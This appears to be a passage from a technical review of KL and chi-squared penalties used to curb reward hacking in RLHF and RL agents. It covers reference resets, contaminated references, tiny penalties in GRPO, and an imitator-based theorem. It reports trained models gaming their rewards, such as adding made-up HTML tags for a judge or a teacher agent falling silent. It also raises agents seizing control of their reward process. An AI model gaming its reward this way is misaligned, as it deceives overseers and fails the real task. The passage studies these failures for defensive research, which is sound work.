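Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with lowering β and found that resets did better in practice. In theory, resets are just an indirect way of lowering β, so a designer who fears reward hacking has no reason to favor them.

The policies were small open models from the Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families, trained to summarise Reddit posts with resets every 200 steps. A large "gold" reward model, Skywork-RewardLlama-3.1-8B, stood in for the true reward. It labelled 278,496 pairs of summaries, which were used to train a smaller reward model as the proxy. It also judged the final summaries against ones written by people.

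| Win rate against human summaries | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets added 8 to 16 points on three of the four models and made no real difference on the fourth. Ackermann and colleagues tuned β separately for each method. For the smaller Pythia model, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets, and no fixed-reference run matched the resets.

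Under the β/k formula, five rounds at β = 0.3 should be equivalent to one long round at β = 0.06. One comparison tested this almost directly. After 1,200 steps, the two runs had roughly the same proxy reward, as predicted, but the five-round run, which used resets, had a clearly higher gold score.

To check whether the gain came from relaxing the penalty gradually, they kept the original reference and lowered the penalty to β/i in round i, which has the same ideal solution as resetting the reference every round. This schedule beat a constant β by a noticeable margin but did worse than the resets. They think this is because a reset keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous round, while a weaker penalty towards the original model lets it drift away.

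Their fuller explanation is based on the shape of the proxy reward around the policy. They call a policy sharp if small random changes to its weights can greatly reduce its proxy reward, and they argue that policies that exploit the proxy tend to be sharp. At the start of each round, the gradient becomes large and the proxy reward climbs quickly. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, the policy becomes less sharp, and the reward model's predictions agree better with the gold model's. The next round therefore starts where the proxy is more accurate. This fits their finding that more steps between resets generally gave better results, although 400 steps per reset took too much compute.

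The explanation is plausible but not proved for language models. The mathematics assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly. The authors also acknowledge that a proxy could be wrong across a broad, flat region, where a small gradient would be falsely reassuring.

The advantage also failed to carry over fully to a second task. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the training pairs and judged the results. Resets scored 17.4% against 16.9% for a fixed reference on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 27.1% against 27.6% at 1.5 billion, and 49.2% against 52.8% at 3 billion. The researchers repeated the whole procedure twice more at the middle size, with new reward models. Resets lost one of these repeats, 22.3% to 25.1%, and won the other, 42.4% to 38.5%. The win came with the most accurate of the three reward models, so the method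 did best where protection was least needed. (Their own proposal, which penalises large gradients directly and drops the KL term, beat the fixed reference every time.)

All these comparisons depend on the gold model or the judge. Without either, a designer would have seen two runs with the same proxy reward and had no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Resetting to a policy that has begun to hack

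A reset changes which behaviour the penalty discourages. In the earlier example at β = 0.3, suppose the policy has come to give the exploit 99.8% of the time. Measured from the original reference, its penalty is about 4.1, which is more than the 3 it gains in proxy reward, so training would move it back toward the original behaviour. After a reset, its penalty is zero. Returning to the original behaviour would now incur a penalty of 1.9 as well as losing the extra proxy reward, so the penalty helps keep the exploit in place.

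Gradual replacement carries the same risk. Some methods use a moving average of recent policies as the reference, which trails slightly behind the policy being trained. Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) warn in *REVA-PO* that such an average absorbs any exploit the policy has learned, so later penalties fail to correct it.

Their own system writes reports on chest X-rays. Its training reward is BLEU-4, which counts the short word sequences that a generated report shares with the radiologist's. A report could score well on BLEU-4 and still miss the disease, so after every pass through the data, the system scores the current model on held-out patients. It uses several measures of text similarity and RadGraph F1, which checks the clinical content and is not part of the training reward. At fixed intervals, it resets both the reference and the policy to the checkpoint with the best score so far, which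 discards any later drift in the policy.

The validation score is a better basis for a reset than the training reward, but the two are only partly independent. Most of the validation score consists of text-similarity measures closely related to BLEU-4, so a model that learned to imitate radiologists' phrasing could trigger a reset without reading the X-rays any better.

The same idea suggests what a designer could reasonably demand before replacing a reference:

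- Experts prefer the candidate's behaviour to the current reference's, without knowing which is which. With 200 comparisons, a win rate of 58% is a little over two standard errors above an even split.
- The reward model still predicts experts' choices between pairs of the candidate's own outputs. Good predictions on the old reference's outputs do not count, because the candidate may have moved somewhere the reward model has never been tested.
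- A measurement kept out of the training reward has improved, such as a clinical score or a delayed laboratory result.

A higher proxy reward is not enough to justify replacing the reference, since reward hacking would also produce one. A small KL distance from the latest reference is not enough either. A strong penalty keeps that distance small in every round, but the policy can still move far from the original checkpoint over ten rounds. Designers who replace the reference should save the original checkpoint and keep measuring the policy's distance from it.

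### Using several references at once

A designer can also keep the old reference while adding a new one. The penalty is then a weighted sum of KL divergences, with weights α₁ to α_K that add up to 1. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, found the exact solution, which earlier work had only approximated. The combined penalty has the same best policy as a penalty towards one reference,

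π_ref(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^α₁ · π₂(y|x)^α₂ · … · π_K(y|x)^α_K

This is a weighted geometric mean, normalised so that the probabilities add up to 1. If any of the models gives a response zero probability, so does the combination.

Suppose one model produces an exploit once in a hundred times and another once in a million. With equal weights, their geometric mean is one in ten thousand before normalising, while their ordinary average is about one in two hundred. Under the geometric mean, a single model that almost never uses the exploit therefore adds a lot of protection, but a useful skill that only one of the models has is suppressed too. Aminian and colleagues show that reversing the direction of the KL divergence gives the ordinary average instead, which keeps every response to which at least one model gives some probability.

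The formula also suggests a safer kind of reset, in which each new reference is a geometric mean of the latest policy and the original checkpoint, with weight α on the original. Over successive rounds, the effective strength then falls towards αβ but never below it, whereas with full resets it falls towards zero. In the earlier example, with β = 0.6 and α = ½, the exploit would never exceed 2%. This limit holds for ideal solutions, and nobody seems to have tested this kind of reset in the experiments described here. It also requires enough memory for an extra model.

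### Very small penalties on tasks with an answer key

Much recent reinforcement learning trains models on mathematics or programming, where a program can check the final answer. Most of it uses a method called GRPO or a close relative, which samples several answers to each question and rewards each one according to how it compares with the others. The published settings vary enormously, on checkable tasks and others:

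- *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assess scientific papers, uses β = 0.1 and keeps its first-stage model frozen as the reference.
- *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses β = 0.01 with the initial checkpoint.
- *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses β = 0.001 for school mathematics.
- *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports better results on mathematics with β = 0.0001 than with 0.001, using a reference that it updates repeatedly.
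- *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics questions, has no KL penalty, because its developers' two GPUs could not hold the policy and a reference model together.

Among larger models, according to Ackermann and colleagues, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty and Kimi K2 kept it.

In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a tiny penalty by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems at three values of β. They measured how often the model solved new problems in a single attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

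| β | MATH, one attempt | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2% | 30.1% | 76.8% |
| 0.0005 | 76.8% | 29.2% | 76.4% |
| 0.001 | 76.3% | 28.5% | 76.6% |

Training without a penalty (β = 0) gave the best single-attempt results on all five of their benchmarks, though the differences are small. Their method trains the model mainly by discouraging wrong answers, which they say makes it less dependent on the penalty than ordinary GRPO. Even so, performance at β = 0 declined noticeably when training went on for hundreds of steps.

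Other results are less consistent. In *GuirlVG*, Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find buttons and other items on a screen. Its accuracy was 83.4% at β = 0.04, 84.7% at 0 and 85.6% at 0.0001. With a variant that scales the penalty by the reward, accuracy was 87.4% at 0.0001 but only 77.5% at 0.000001. With a coefficient that small, the penalty is practically zero, so accuracy should have been close to 84.7%. The seven-point gap suggests that runs vary too much for single results to rank the settings. In *Target Policy Optimization*, by contrast, removing the penalty made GRPO collapse on small tasks that gave a reward only at the end.

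Dymetman explains what a small penalty does when answers earn either 1 or 0. If the reference model passes the check with probability A, the closed form gives a pass rate of

A·e^(1/β) / (A·e^(1/β) + 1 − A)

A designer can also do this calculation in reverse and choose β from the pass rate they want. Going from 20% to 90% requires a β of about 0.28. In the ideal solution, all passing answers keep their relative probabilities, even as β approaches zero. At exactly zero, the objective no longer favors keeping them, and a model that repeats one passing answer scores as well as one that gives many. Dymetman argues that real models, which cannot represent the ideal solution exactly, tend to collapse onto a few passing answers as β gets small.

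Removing the penalty reduces the variety of answers when the answer key is reliable, but it is more dangerous when the checker can be fooled. If one in twenty of the reference model's passing answers fools the checker, the ideal solution keeps that same proportion among its passing answers at any positive β. Without a penalty, a model can get a perfect score even if every one of its answers fools the checker.

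To distinguish the two cases, Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, once with rewards from an answer key and once with rewards from another language model that judged the answers and could see the correct one. They measured real accuracy both times.

| Accuracy on new problems | Rewards from the answer key | Rewards from the judge |
|---|---|---|
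| Before training | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| β = 0.05 | 72.4% | 55.5% |

The penalty made almost no difference with the answer key, but with the judge, the model lost its ability to do the task without it. A smaller model showed a weaker version of the same pattern: the penalty lowered its performance by 8 points with the answer key and raised it by 3.5 with the judge. When the smaller model was trained with the judge and no penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while real accuracy peaked early, and the model added extra brackets and made-up HTML tags to its answers.

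## How a poor reference policy weakens the protection

A penalty keeps an agent close to the reference policy, whether that policy is good or bad. It protects less if the reference performs badly or already exploits the proxy, or if the agent reaches states the reference never visits. It also protects less if the reference is an imitation that gives some probability to actions its demonstrator would never take. These problems can occur while the proxy score is rising and the measured distance from the reference is small.

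### A reference that performs badly

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a later version of the paper that introduced ORPO, gives the main guarantee for penalised training. It sets the penalty strength at λ = σ·√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy and r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. If a policy's proxy return minus λ√χ² is higher than the reference's proxy return, the policy's true return is also higher than the reference's.

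The guarantee only compares the trained policy with the reference. Suppose the reference for an insulin controller comes from the records of a negligent clinic. A trained controller that keeps patients only slightly healthier than that clinic did satisfies the guarantee and, by definition, has not hacked its reward, but nobody should use it.

A poor reference also increases the penalty on good behaviour. If the reference spends half its time in good states, a policy that spends all its time there is at a distance √χ² of 1 from the reference. If the reference spends a hundredth of its time there, the distance is 9.95. A policy that always uses an exploit the reference uses a hundredth of the time is at the same distance, because the penalty depends on how rare a behaviour is under the reference, not on whether it is good.

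The quality of the reference policy may explain some of the differences between the tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues studied. With λ tuned on the true reward, their best penalised policies closed 84% of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward in the traffic task, and 86% in the insulin task. In the pandemic simulator they closed only 21%, with a best score of −10.24. Perhaps much better lockdown policies differ from all the strategies that the reference imitated, so a penalty weak enough to allow them also allows the exploit. Nobody has tested this by rerunning the task with a better reference.

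More direct evidence about reference quality comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO subtracts the log-probability the model gives the rejected answer from the log-probability it gives the preferred one. It does the same calculation for the reference policy and subtracts that result from the model's. The larger the final difference, the less the pair influences training.

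The protection weakens when the reference favours the rejected answer. Suppose the reference's margin is −3 and the model in training has reached −1. The model still favours the rejected answer, but its margin is 2 higher than the reference's. At β = 1, the pair's weight in the gradient is therefore only 0.12, compared with 0.73 for a neutral reference. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this "premature satisfaction". It proposes treating the reference as neutral on such pairs and using ordinary DPO on the rest. The paper also cites several studies in which a stronger or better-matched reference made training more stable and improved the final model. *Pre-DPO* (2025) goes further by using a model that has already been through preference training as a "guiding" reference, which also improved results.

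These studies measured how good the final model was, not how well it resisted reward hacking. A reference policy already trained on a set of preferences may have absorbed their errors. If the next round of training uses the same preferences, the penalty will do little to discourage those errors.

Low quality is the easiest fault to detect, because the reference is a single fixed policy. A designer who cannot evaluate the true reward throughout training may still be able to evaluate it once, on a few hundred rollouts of the reference. Specialists could compare its glucose traces with those of ordinary patients, without knowing which are which. If they judge the reference's traces to be worse, the designer can look for a better demonstrator, or clone only the episodes in the log that the specialists consider best. Picking episodes by proxy score instead would build the proxy's errors into the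 reference. The drawback of dropping episodes is that the reference then covers fewer situations.

### Places the reference never visits

The guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues has a condition. The trained policy must not visit any pair of state and action that the reference never visits:

μ_ref(s, a) = 0 implies μ_π(s, a) = 0

The guarantee requires absolute continuity, meaning that the reference policy must have some chance of reaching every state and action that the trained policy reaches. If the trained policy breaks this condition, the ratio μ_π / μ_ref has a zero denominator, χ² is infinite and the guarantee gives no protection. The condition also has a practical purpose, because the correlation r describes only the states and actions that the reference policy reaches.

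In theory, the infinite penalty keeps the agent out of such places. But the training algorithm uses a discriminator's estimate of the ratio, which can be small where the real ratio is infinite.

Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator in the original ORPO code learned very little. It received only a few updates per round of training, and in the traffic simulator its loss stayed at about 1.4. A discriminator that outputs zero for everything has a loss of 2 ln 2, or 1.39, so this one hardly did better than chance. When they trained it for 200 passes over the data per round, the loss fell below 0.2 within a round.

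A flat loss can mean that the discriminator is undertrained or that the two policies behave alike. The lowest loss any discriminator can reach is 2 ln 2 (about 1.39) minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between two distributions that runs from 0 to 0.69. If the policies behave alike, the divergence is near 0 and even a perfect discriminator stays at about 1.39. To tell the two cases apart, a designer can train a copy of the discriminator for much longer and test it on new rollouts. If the loss on those rollouts falls, the original was undertrained. The rollouts need to be new because a network that goes over the same 40,000 pairs 200 times may memorise them.

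Liu and colleagues then measured how much time each trained policy spent in pairs that the reference never visited. They compared the original ORPO, ORPO with the better-trained discriminator, and their own max-min method, which trains against the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation.

| Time in unseen pairs | Original ORPO | ORPO, better-trained discriminator | Max-min method |
|---|---|---|---|
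| Traffic | 0.038% | 0.018% | 0% |
| Tomatoes | 0.025% | 0.0031% | 0.0010% |

Better training halved the time in traffic and cut it by a factor of eight in the tomato grid.

All of these shares are tiny, and whether they matter depends on how bad the unseen pairs can be. For the original ORPO in the tomato grid, the unseen pairs would have to score 4,000 standard deviations below the reference's average to lower the policy's true return by one standard deviation, which seems implausible. In medicine, however, a single unseen state could kill a patient, and an average over time would then be the wrong measure.

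The share of time spent in unseen pairs also varies widely with the settings. In the tomato grid, the max-min method spent 1.05% of its time in unseen pairs with an assumed correlation of 0.7, about a thousand times as much as with 0.4. The original ORPO reached 3.2% at one penalty strength. Designers should therefore measure unseen occupancy for the specific policy they are considering, rather than rely on a figure published for the method.

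Unseen pairs are also hard to count. The tomato grid has a limited number of pairs, so Liu and colleagues could sample 1,000 trajectories and count directly. In traffic, where states are continuous, they counted the pairs for which the discriminator's output was infinite, so the count depends on the same discriminator whose reliability is in doubt. They found no unseen pairs in the pandemic and insulin tasks, but they warn that the discriminator may have been undertrained there or unable to detect rare events. Extra training barely lowered its loss on those two tasks, so they stopped training early. Finding no unseen pairs in the insulin task is therefore weak evidence that the reference covered everything the controller did.

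Liu and colleagues prove that the error in the discriminator's estimated ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, down to a floor, so halving the error can take sixteen times as much data. Their bound covers only the average error over pairs that the reference policy visits, so the discriminator could be badly wrong about a pair that the reference never visits without affecting the bound.

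Training the discriminator better had mixed effects on the true reward:

| True score (higher is better) | Reference policy | Original ORPO | ORPO, better-trained discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 |
| Insulin | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,300 |
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 |

In the pandemic task, improving the discriminator turned a policy that had hacked its reward into one that beat the reference policy. In the traffic and tomato tasks, it reduced the improvement over the reference policy. One possible reason is that the same penalty strength λ restricts the agent more when the discriminator is accurate, so a λ tuned with a poor discriminator is too strong for a good one. Anyone who improves the discriminator should probably choose λ again.

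A designer can check a discriminator on a case where the answer is known. They can train a policy on the proxy with no penalty until it does something absurd, such as parking cars on the ramp, then mix a few of its rollouts into a batch from the reference policy. If the discriminator doesn't give the absurd behavior extreme scores, it is unlikely to detect subtler departures from the reference.

If coverage is poor, the designer can collect more rollouts of the reference from a wider range of starting points. Comparing states alone may also help. Laidlaw and colleagues show that their guarantee holds for state occupancies when both rewards depend only on the state. The reference then needs to have visited each state, but not to have tried every action there. A cruder safeguard is to hand control back to the reference whenever the agent leaves the recorded range, for example when glucose rises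 above every reading in the log.

Language models technically satisfy the condition, because they give every possible response some probability. But a response with a probability of one in a trillion will not appear in any sample that experts label, so the measured correlation gives no information about it.

### Exploits that the reference already contains

The penalty protects against an exploit only if the exploit is rare under the reference policy. A reference trained on human records can pick up behaviour that the designer wants to prevent, such as a clinic's practice of underdosing patients to save money. A developer can also make an exploit more common under the reference by resetting the reference to a policy that has started to hack the reward.

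An invented example with three states shows the effect:

| State | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 1 | 1 |
| Hack | −5 | 2 |

The reference spends half its time in the ordinary state, a small share in the hack state and the rest in the good state. For simplicity, we assume the agent can divide its time among the three states as it likes. The table shows what happens as the reference spends a larger share of its time in the hack state, if the designer measures r correctly and sets λ = σ·√(1 − r²).

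| Time the reference spends hacking | 0.01% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation r | 0.99 | 0.43 | −0.21 |
| Penalty strength λ | 0.070 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| True return of the reference | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Time the best penalised policy spends hacking | 0.17% | 4.1% | 18% |
| True return of that policy | 0.99 | 0.75 | −0.10 |

In the 1% case, the reference spends 49% of its time in the good state, so its average true reward is 0.49 − 0.05 = 0.44 and its average proxy reward is 0.49 + 0.02 = 0.51. The variances are 0.5464 for the true reward and 0.2699 for the proxy. The average product of the two rewards is 0.49 − 0.10 = 0.39, which gives a covariance of 0.39 − 0.44 × 0.51 = 0.1656. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives r = 0.43. The proxy's standard deviation is 0.52, so λ is 0.52 × 0.90 = 0.47.

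A policy that hacks all the time has √χ² = √(1/0.01 − 1) = 9.95. The next table compares this policy with three others, first using the correct λ and then using the λ obtained by assuming r = 0.99.

| Policy | √χ² | Penalised score, λ = 0.47 | Penalised score, λ = 0.073 | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Always good | 1.02 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 96% good, 4% hack | 1.02 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
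| Always hack | 9.95 | −2.66 | 1.27 | −5 |

Constant hacking is heavily unprofitable with the correct λ, but an error in the assumed correlation lowers the penalty to 0.73. Because the proxy reward is 2, constant hacking then becomes the best possible policy, even though the proxy, the reference and the environment are unchanged.

Even with the correct λ, the best policy hacks four times as often as the reference. It satisfies the guarantee because it spends nearly all the rest of its time in the good state. That may be acceptable in a traffic system, but it would not be if the hack state were a dangerous overdose.

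At 5%, the correlation is negative and the guarantee no longer applies. The formula for λ still gives a plausible value, 0.58, because it squares r, which removes the sign. The agent then gets a true return of −0.10. This is reward hacking by definition, because it is lower than the reference policy's return of 0.20. A designer who finds a negative correlation needs a different proxy or a cleaner reference policy.

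A developer can easily overestimate the correlation r, either by measuring it on an early checkpoint and keeping the figure after replacing the reference, or by collecting too few expert labels. If experts label 50 randomly chosen states from the reference with 1% hacks, there is a 61% chance that none of them is a hack. The proxy then matches the expert labels perfectly, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the formula gives λ = 0. If exactly one of the 50 is a hack, with 25 ordinary states and 24 good ones, the estimate drops to 0.17. The developer needs about 300 independent labels for a 95% chance of seeing at least one hack, or about 30,000 if only 0.01% of states are hacks. States from the same episode resemble each other, so in practice these numbers are higher.

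Sorting recorded states by proxy reward finds hacks with much less effort than sampling at random. In the example, the hack state has the highest proxy reward, so the roughly 100 hacks among 10,000 recorded states all come out on top, and an expert will find them within minutes. The designer cannot treat these labels as a random sample when estimating r. The search also misses exploits that earn a little extra at every step, like a parked car that slightly raises the average speed for an hour, so it is worth sorting whole episodes too.

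The best repair is to remove the episodes that contain the exploit, rebuild the reference and measure r again. In the example, lowering r from 1% to 0.01% increases the distance between the reference and a policy that always hacks from 9.95 to 100, and the best policy's true return rises from 0.75 to 0.99. If the reference is a program, adding a rule that blocks the exploit may be enough.

The case against contaminated references rests mostly on arithmetic, because none of the experiments described so far deliberately added an exploit to a reference to test how training responds. Such an experiment would be easy to run in a simulator. In the traffic task, for example, one could replace 0.01%, 1% or 5% of the reference's episodes with episodes of the parked car and rerun ORPO at several values of λ.

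### An imitation that cannot rule things out

A cloned reference policy can fail even when the demonstrator is excellent and the data are clean. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL penalty towards an imitator may not restrain a capable agent, because a careful imitator must assign some probability to things it has no evidence about.

Training ensures that the imitator gives a fair probability to whatever the trusted demonstrator does, and the penalty keeps the agent close to the imitator. Neither ensures that the agent stays close to the demonstrator. Suppose a nurse never gives ten times the normal dose, and the imitator gives that dose a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from the nurse to the imitator is only 0.01, so the imitation looks excellent. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from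 the imitator but an infinite one from the nurse.

More training data would push the 1% down, but Cohen and colleagues show why this may not work in new situations. They study an ideal Bayesian imitator that keeps a huge collection of computer programs, each a complete hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its initial weight. As data arrive, programs that predicted the demonstrator well gain weight, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

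For any program that predicts the demonstrator well, there is a second program that behaves identically until some event happens, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. The two programs make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of data from before it can separate them. The second program is longer by Δ bits, which cover a description of the event, a description of the reward, a target for how much reward to reach, and a fixed amount of code for the search. Its weight is therefore 2^(−Δ) times the first program's. Summing over all the programs shows that the imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ).

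The main theorem is that whenever something happens for the first time, there is a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward from then on and whose KL divergence from the imitator is at most about Δ bits. If Δ were 20, for example, the imitator would give the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about one in a million, and adopting it would add at most about 13.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). This increase happens only once, however long the agent continues the behaviour. The agent can behave exactly like the imitator, adding no divergence, until a suitable event occurs.

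The limit does not depend directly on the amount of training data or on how safe the demonstrator was. As the data grows, fewer events count as new, so the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes harder to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of that event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

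The result is alarming only if a nearly maximal reward is a bad outcome. Cohen and colleagues think it often is, because a very capable agent may find that the surest way to keep its reward at the maximum is to take control of the process that sets it. The result is less worrying if the reward can be trusted, but in that case the penalty is also less necessary.

Changing the distance measure could strengthen or weaken the protection. Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, is worse than limiting KL. Under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the faulty reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the demonstrator. A χ² penalty might do better. In the example with Δ = 20, the corresponding upper limit on √χ², taken over whole sequences of actions, is about 1,000,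 compared with 13.9 for KL. The actual χ² penalty could be lower than this limit, and their experiment did not include χ².

The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each reply was, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the agent's reference policy. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

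Cohen and colleagues first tried a constant KL penalty on each token, but they could not find a strength that worked. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They switched to giving the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence leaves room for many more replies. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more of them. It used most of its budget on the first few turns and very little after that, as in the proof, where the agent uses budget only once, when it switches to a simple behaviour. With 10 nats, the teacher moved in the same direction but could not silence the student completely.

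When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of cases and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. It preferred the 10-nat agent's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 82.3%.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour that the reference policy, Mixtral, shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is further from real human behaviour than from Mixtral, and the budget overstates the protection.

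Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the same total KL budget lowered the average KL per token, but silence was about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A developer who watches only the KL per token could miss a complete change in behaviour. It is better to track the total KL for each episode and plot when it accumulates. A burst at the start followed by almost nothing suggests that the agent has switched to a different pattern of behaviour and stayed there.

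The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and no real system can be one, because the full calculation is impossible. The theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy with low KL divergence from the reference policy exists, but ordinary training might not find it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not confirm that reward-maximising behaviour is easy to describe, because silence is a simple pattern for reasons unrelated to its high reward. Mixtral's training text may also contain badly formatted transcripts with many empty lines, in which case the probability it gives to silence reflects its data and not its uncertainty. The experiment does show that a limited KL budget was enough to allow a bad policy that the designers had not intended.

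Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I *mightn't* do". Their alternative imitator keeps the set of hypotheses that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Here is an invented example with three equally plausible hypotheses about a nurse:

| | Usual dose | No dose | Tenfold dose | Ask for help |
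|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Hypothesis B | 80% | 20% | 0% | – |
| Hypothesis C | 70% | 27% | 3% | – |
| Ordinary imitator (average) | 80% | 19% | 1% | – |
| Cautious imitator (minimum) | 70% | 10% | 0% | 20% |

The ordinary imitator allows the tenfold dose because one hypothesis allows it, while the cautious imitator rules it out because two hypotheses do. The cautious imitator's probabilities add up to only 80%, and with the remaining 20% probability it asks a human what to do.

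If the correct hypothesis is in the plausible set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the real demonstrator would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the demonstrator. To include the correct hypothesis with high probability, the designer has to set the threshold for "plausible" low enough, but a lower threshold admits more hypotheses, which leads to more disagreement among them and more requests for help.

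The imitator's requests for help become rarer over time, but perhaps slowly. Cohen and others proved in earlier work that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum. That still allows the probability to fall as slowly as t^(−0.34), where t is the number of decisions so far. An imitator at that rate would still ask for help two or three times a day after a million decisions, or nine and a half years of insulin dosing.

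More seriously, nobody knows how to build the cautious imitator efficiently, which is why Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the plausible set, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every hypothesis that matters. Neural networks trained on the same data can easily agree in unfamiliar states and all be wrong, as the collapsed variances in Rudner and colleagues' door-opening experiment showed. The cautious rule would also prevent an agent from doing anything that no plausible demonstrator would do, including things that are better than any human has thought of.

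If a trusted program exists, a designer using an occupancy penalty can avoid the problem by running the program itself as the reference. A PID controller that never gives a tenfold dose assigns that dose a probability of exactly zero. The penalty then depends on how well the discriminator detects when the agent does something the controller never does, which the designer can test.

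## Calculating the penalty strength from the correlation between proxy and true reward

Once designers have a reference policy worth staying close to, they can calculate the penalty strength from the formula quoted earlier, λ = σ·√(1 − r²). They can easily compute σ, the proxy's standard deviation, from recorded runs of the reference policy. The correlation r is harder to get, because experts have to score some of the states the policy visits and the actions it takes there. A short derivation of the formula shows what the guarantee depends on.

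### Where the formula comes from

P and T are the proxy and true rewards, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. When a trained policy replaces the reference, the mean of P rises by x, the standardised proxy gain, and the mean of T changes by an unknown amount G. The designer wants to know whether G is positive.

Laidlaw and colleagues split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder W:

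P = r·T + W

Under the reference policy, W has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². Averaging both sides over the states and actions of the trained policy gives

x = r·G + (average of W under the trained policy)

The last term makes reward hacking possible. A policy can raise x by going more often to places where W is high, which is where the proxy is higher than expected given the true reward.

To limit that term, let w be the ratio μ_π / μ_ref. The average of W under the trained policy equals the average of (w − 1)·W under the reference policy, because W alone averages 0 there. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. For W that size is √(1 − r²), and for w − 1 it is √χ². So

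x − r·G ≤ √((1 − r²)·χ²)

G ≥ (x − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

Only x and χ² depend on the trained policy, so maximising the right-hand side is the same as maximising J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²). The guarantee holds if and only if λ is at least this large.

| Correlation r | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ as a multiple of σ | 0.995 | 0.954 | 0.866 | 0.714 | 0.436 | 0.141 |

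λ depends only weakly on r. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts λ from 0.995σ to 0.436σ, a factor of 2.3. Getting σ right matters much more. In the control tasks of Laidlaw and colleagues, σ ranges from 0.0002 in traffic to 0.08 in the pandemic simulator, so a λ copied from one task to the other would be wrong by a factor of 400.

The flatness ends above 0.9. Between 0.9 and 0.99, λ falls by another factor of three, and at r = 1 it is zero. An overestimate of r therefore does most damage when the proxy already looks excellent, as in the earlier three-state example, where assuming 0.99 made constant hacking the best policy.

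### A sharper bound with the same break-even point

Liu and colleagues reach a stronger result by looking for the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. They use Lagrange multipliers, but splitting the true reward instead of the proxy leads to the same place:

T = r·P + V

Here V is uncorrelated with P under the reference policy, so subtracting a multiple of P from w − 1 does not change the average of (w − 1)·V. The best multiple to subtract is x·P, which reduces the mean square from χ² to χ² − x². The bound becomes

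G ≥ r·x − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − x²)

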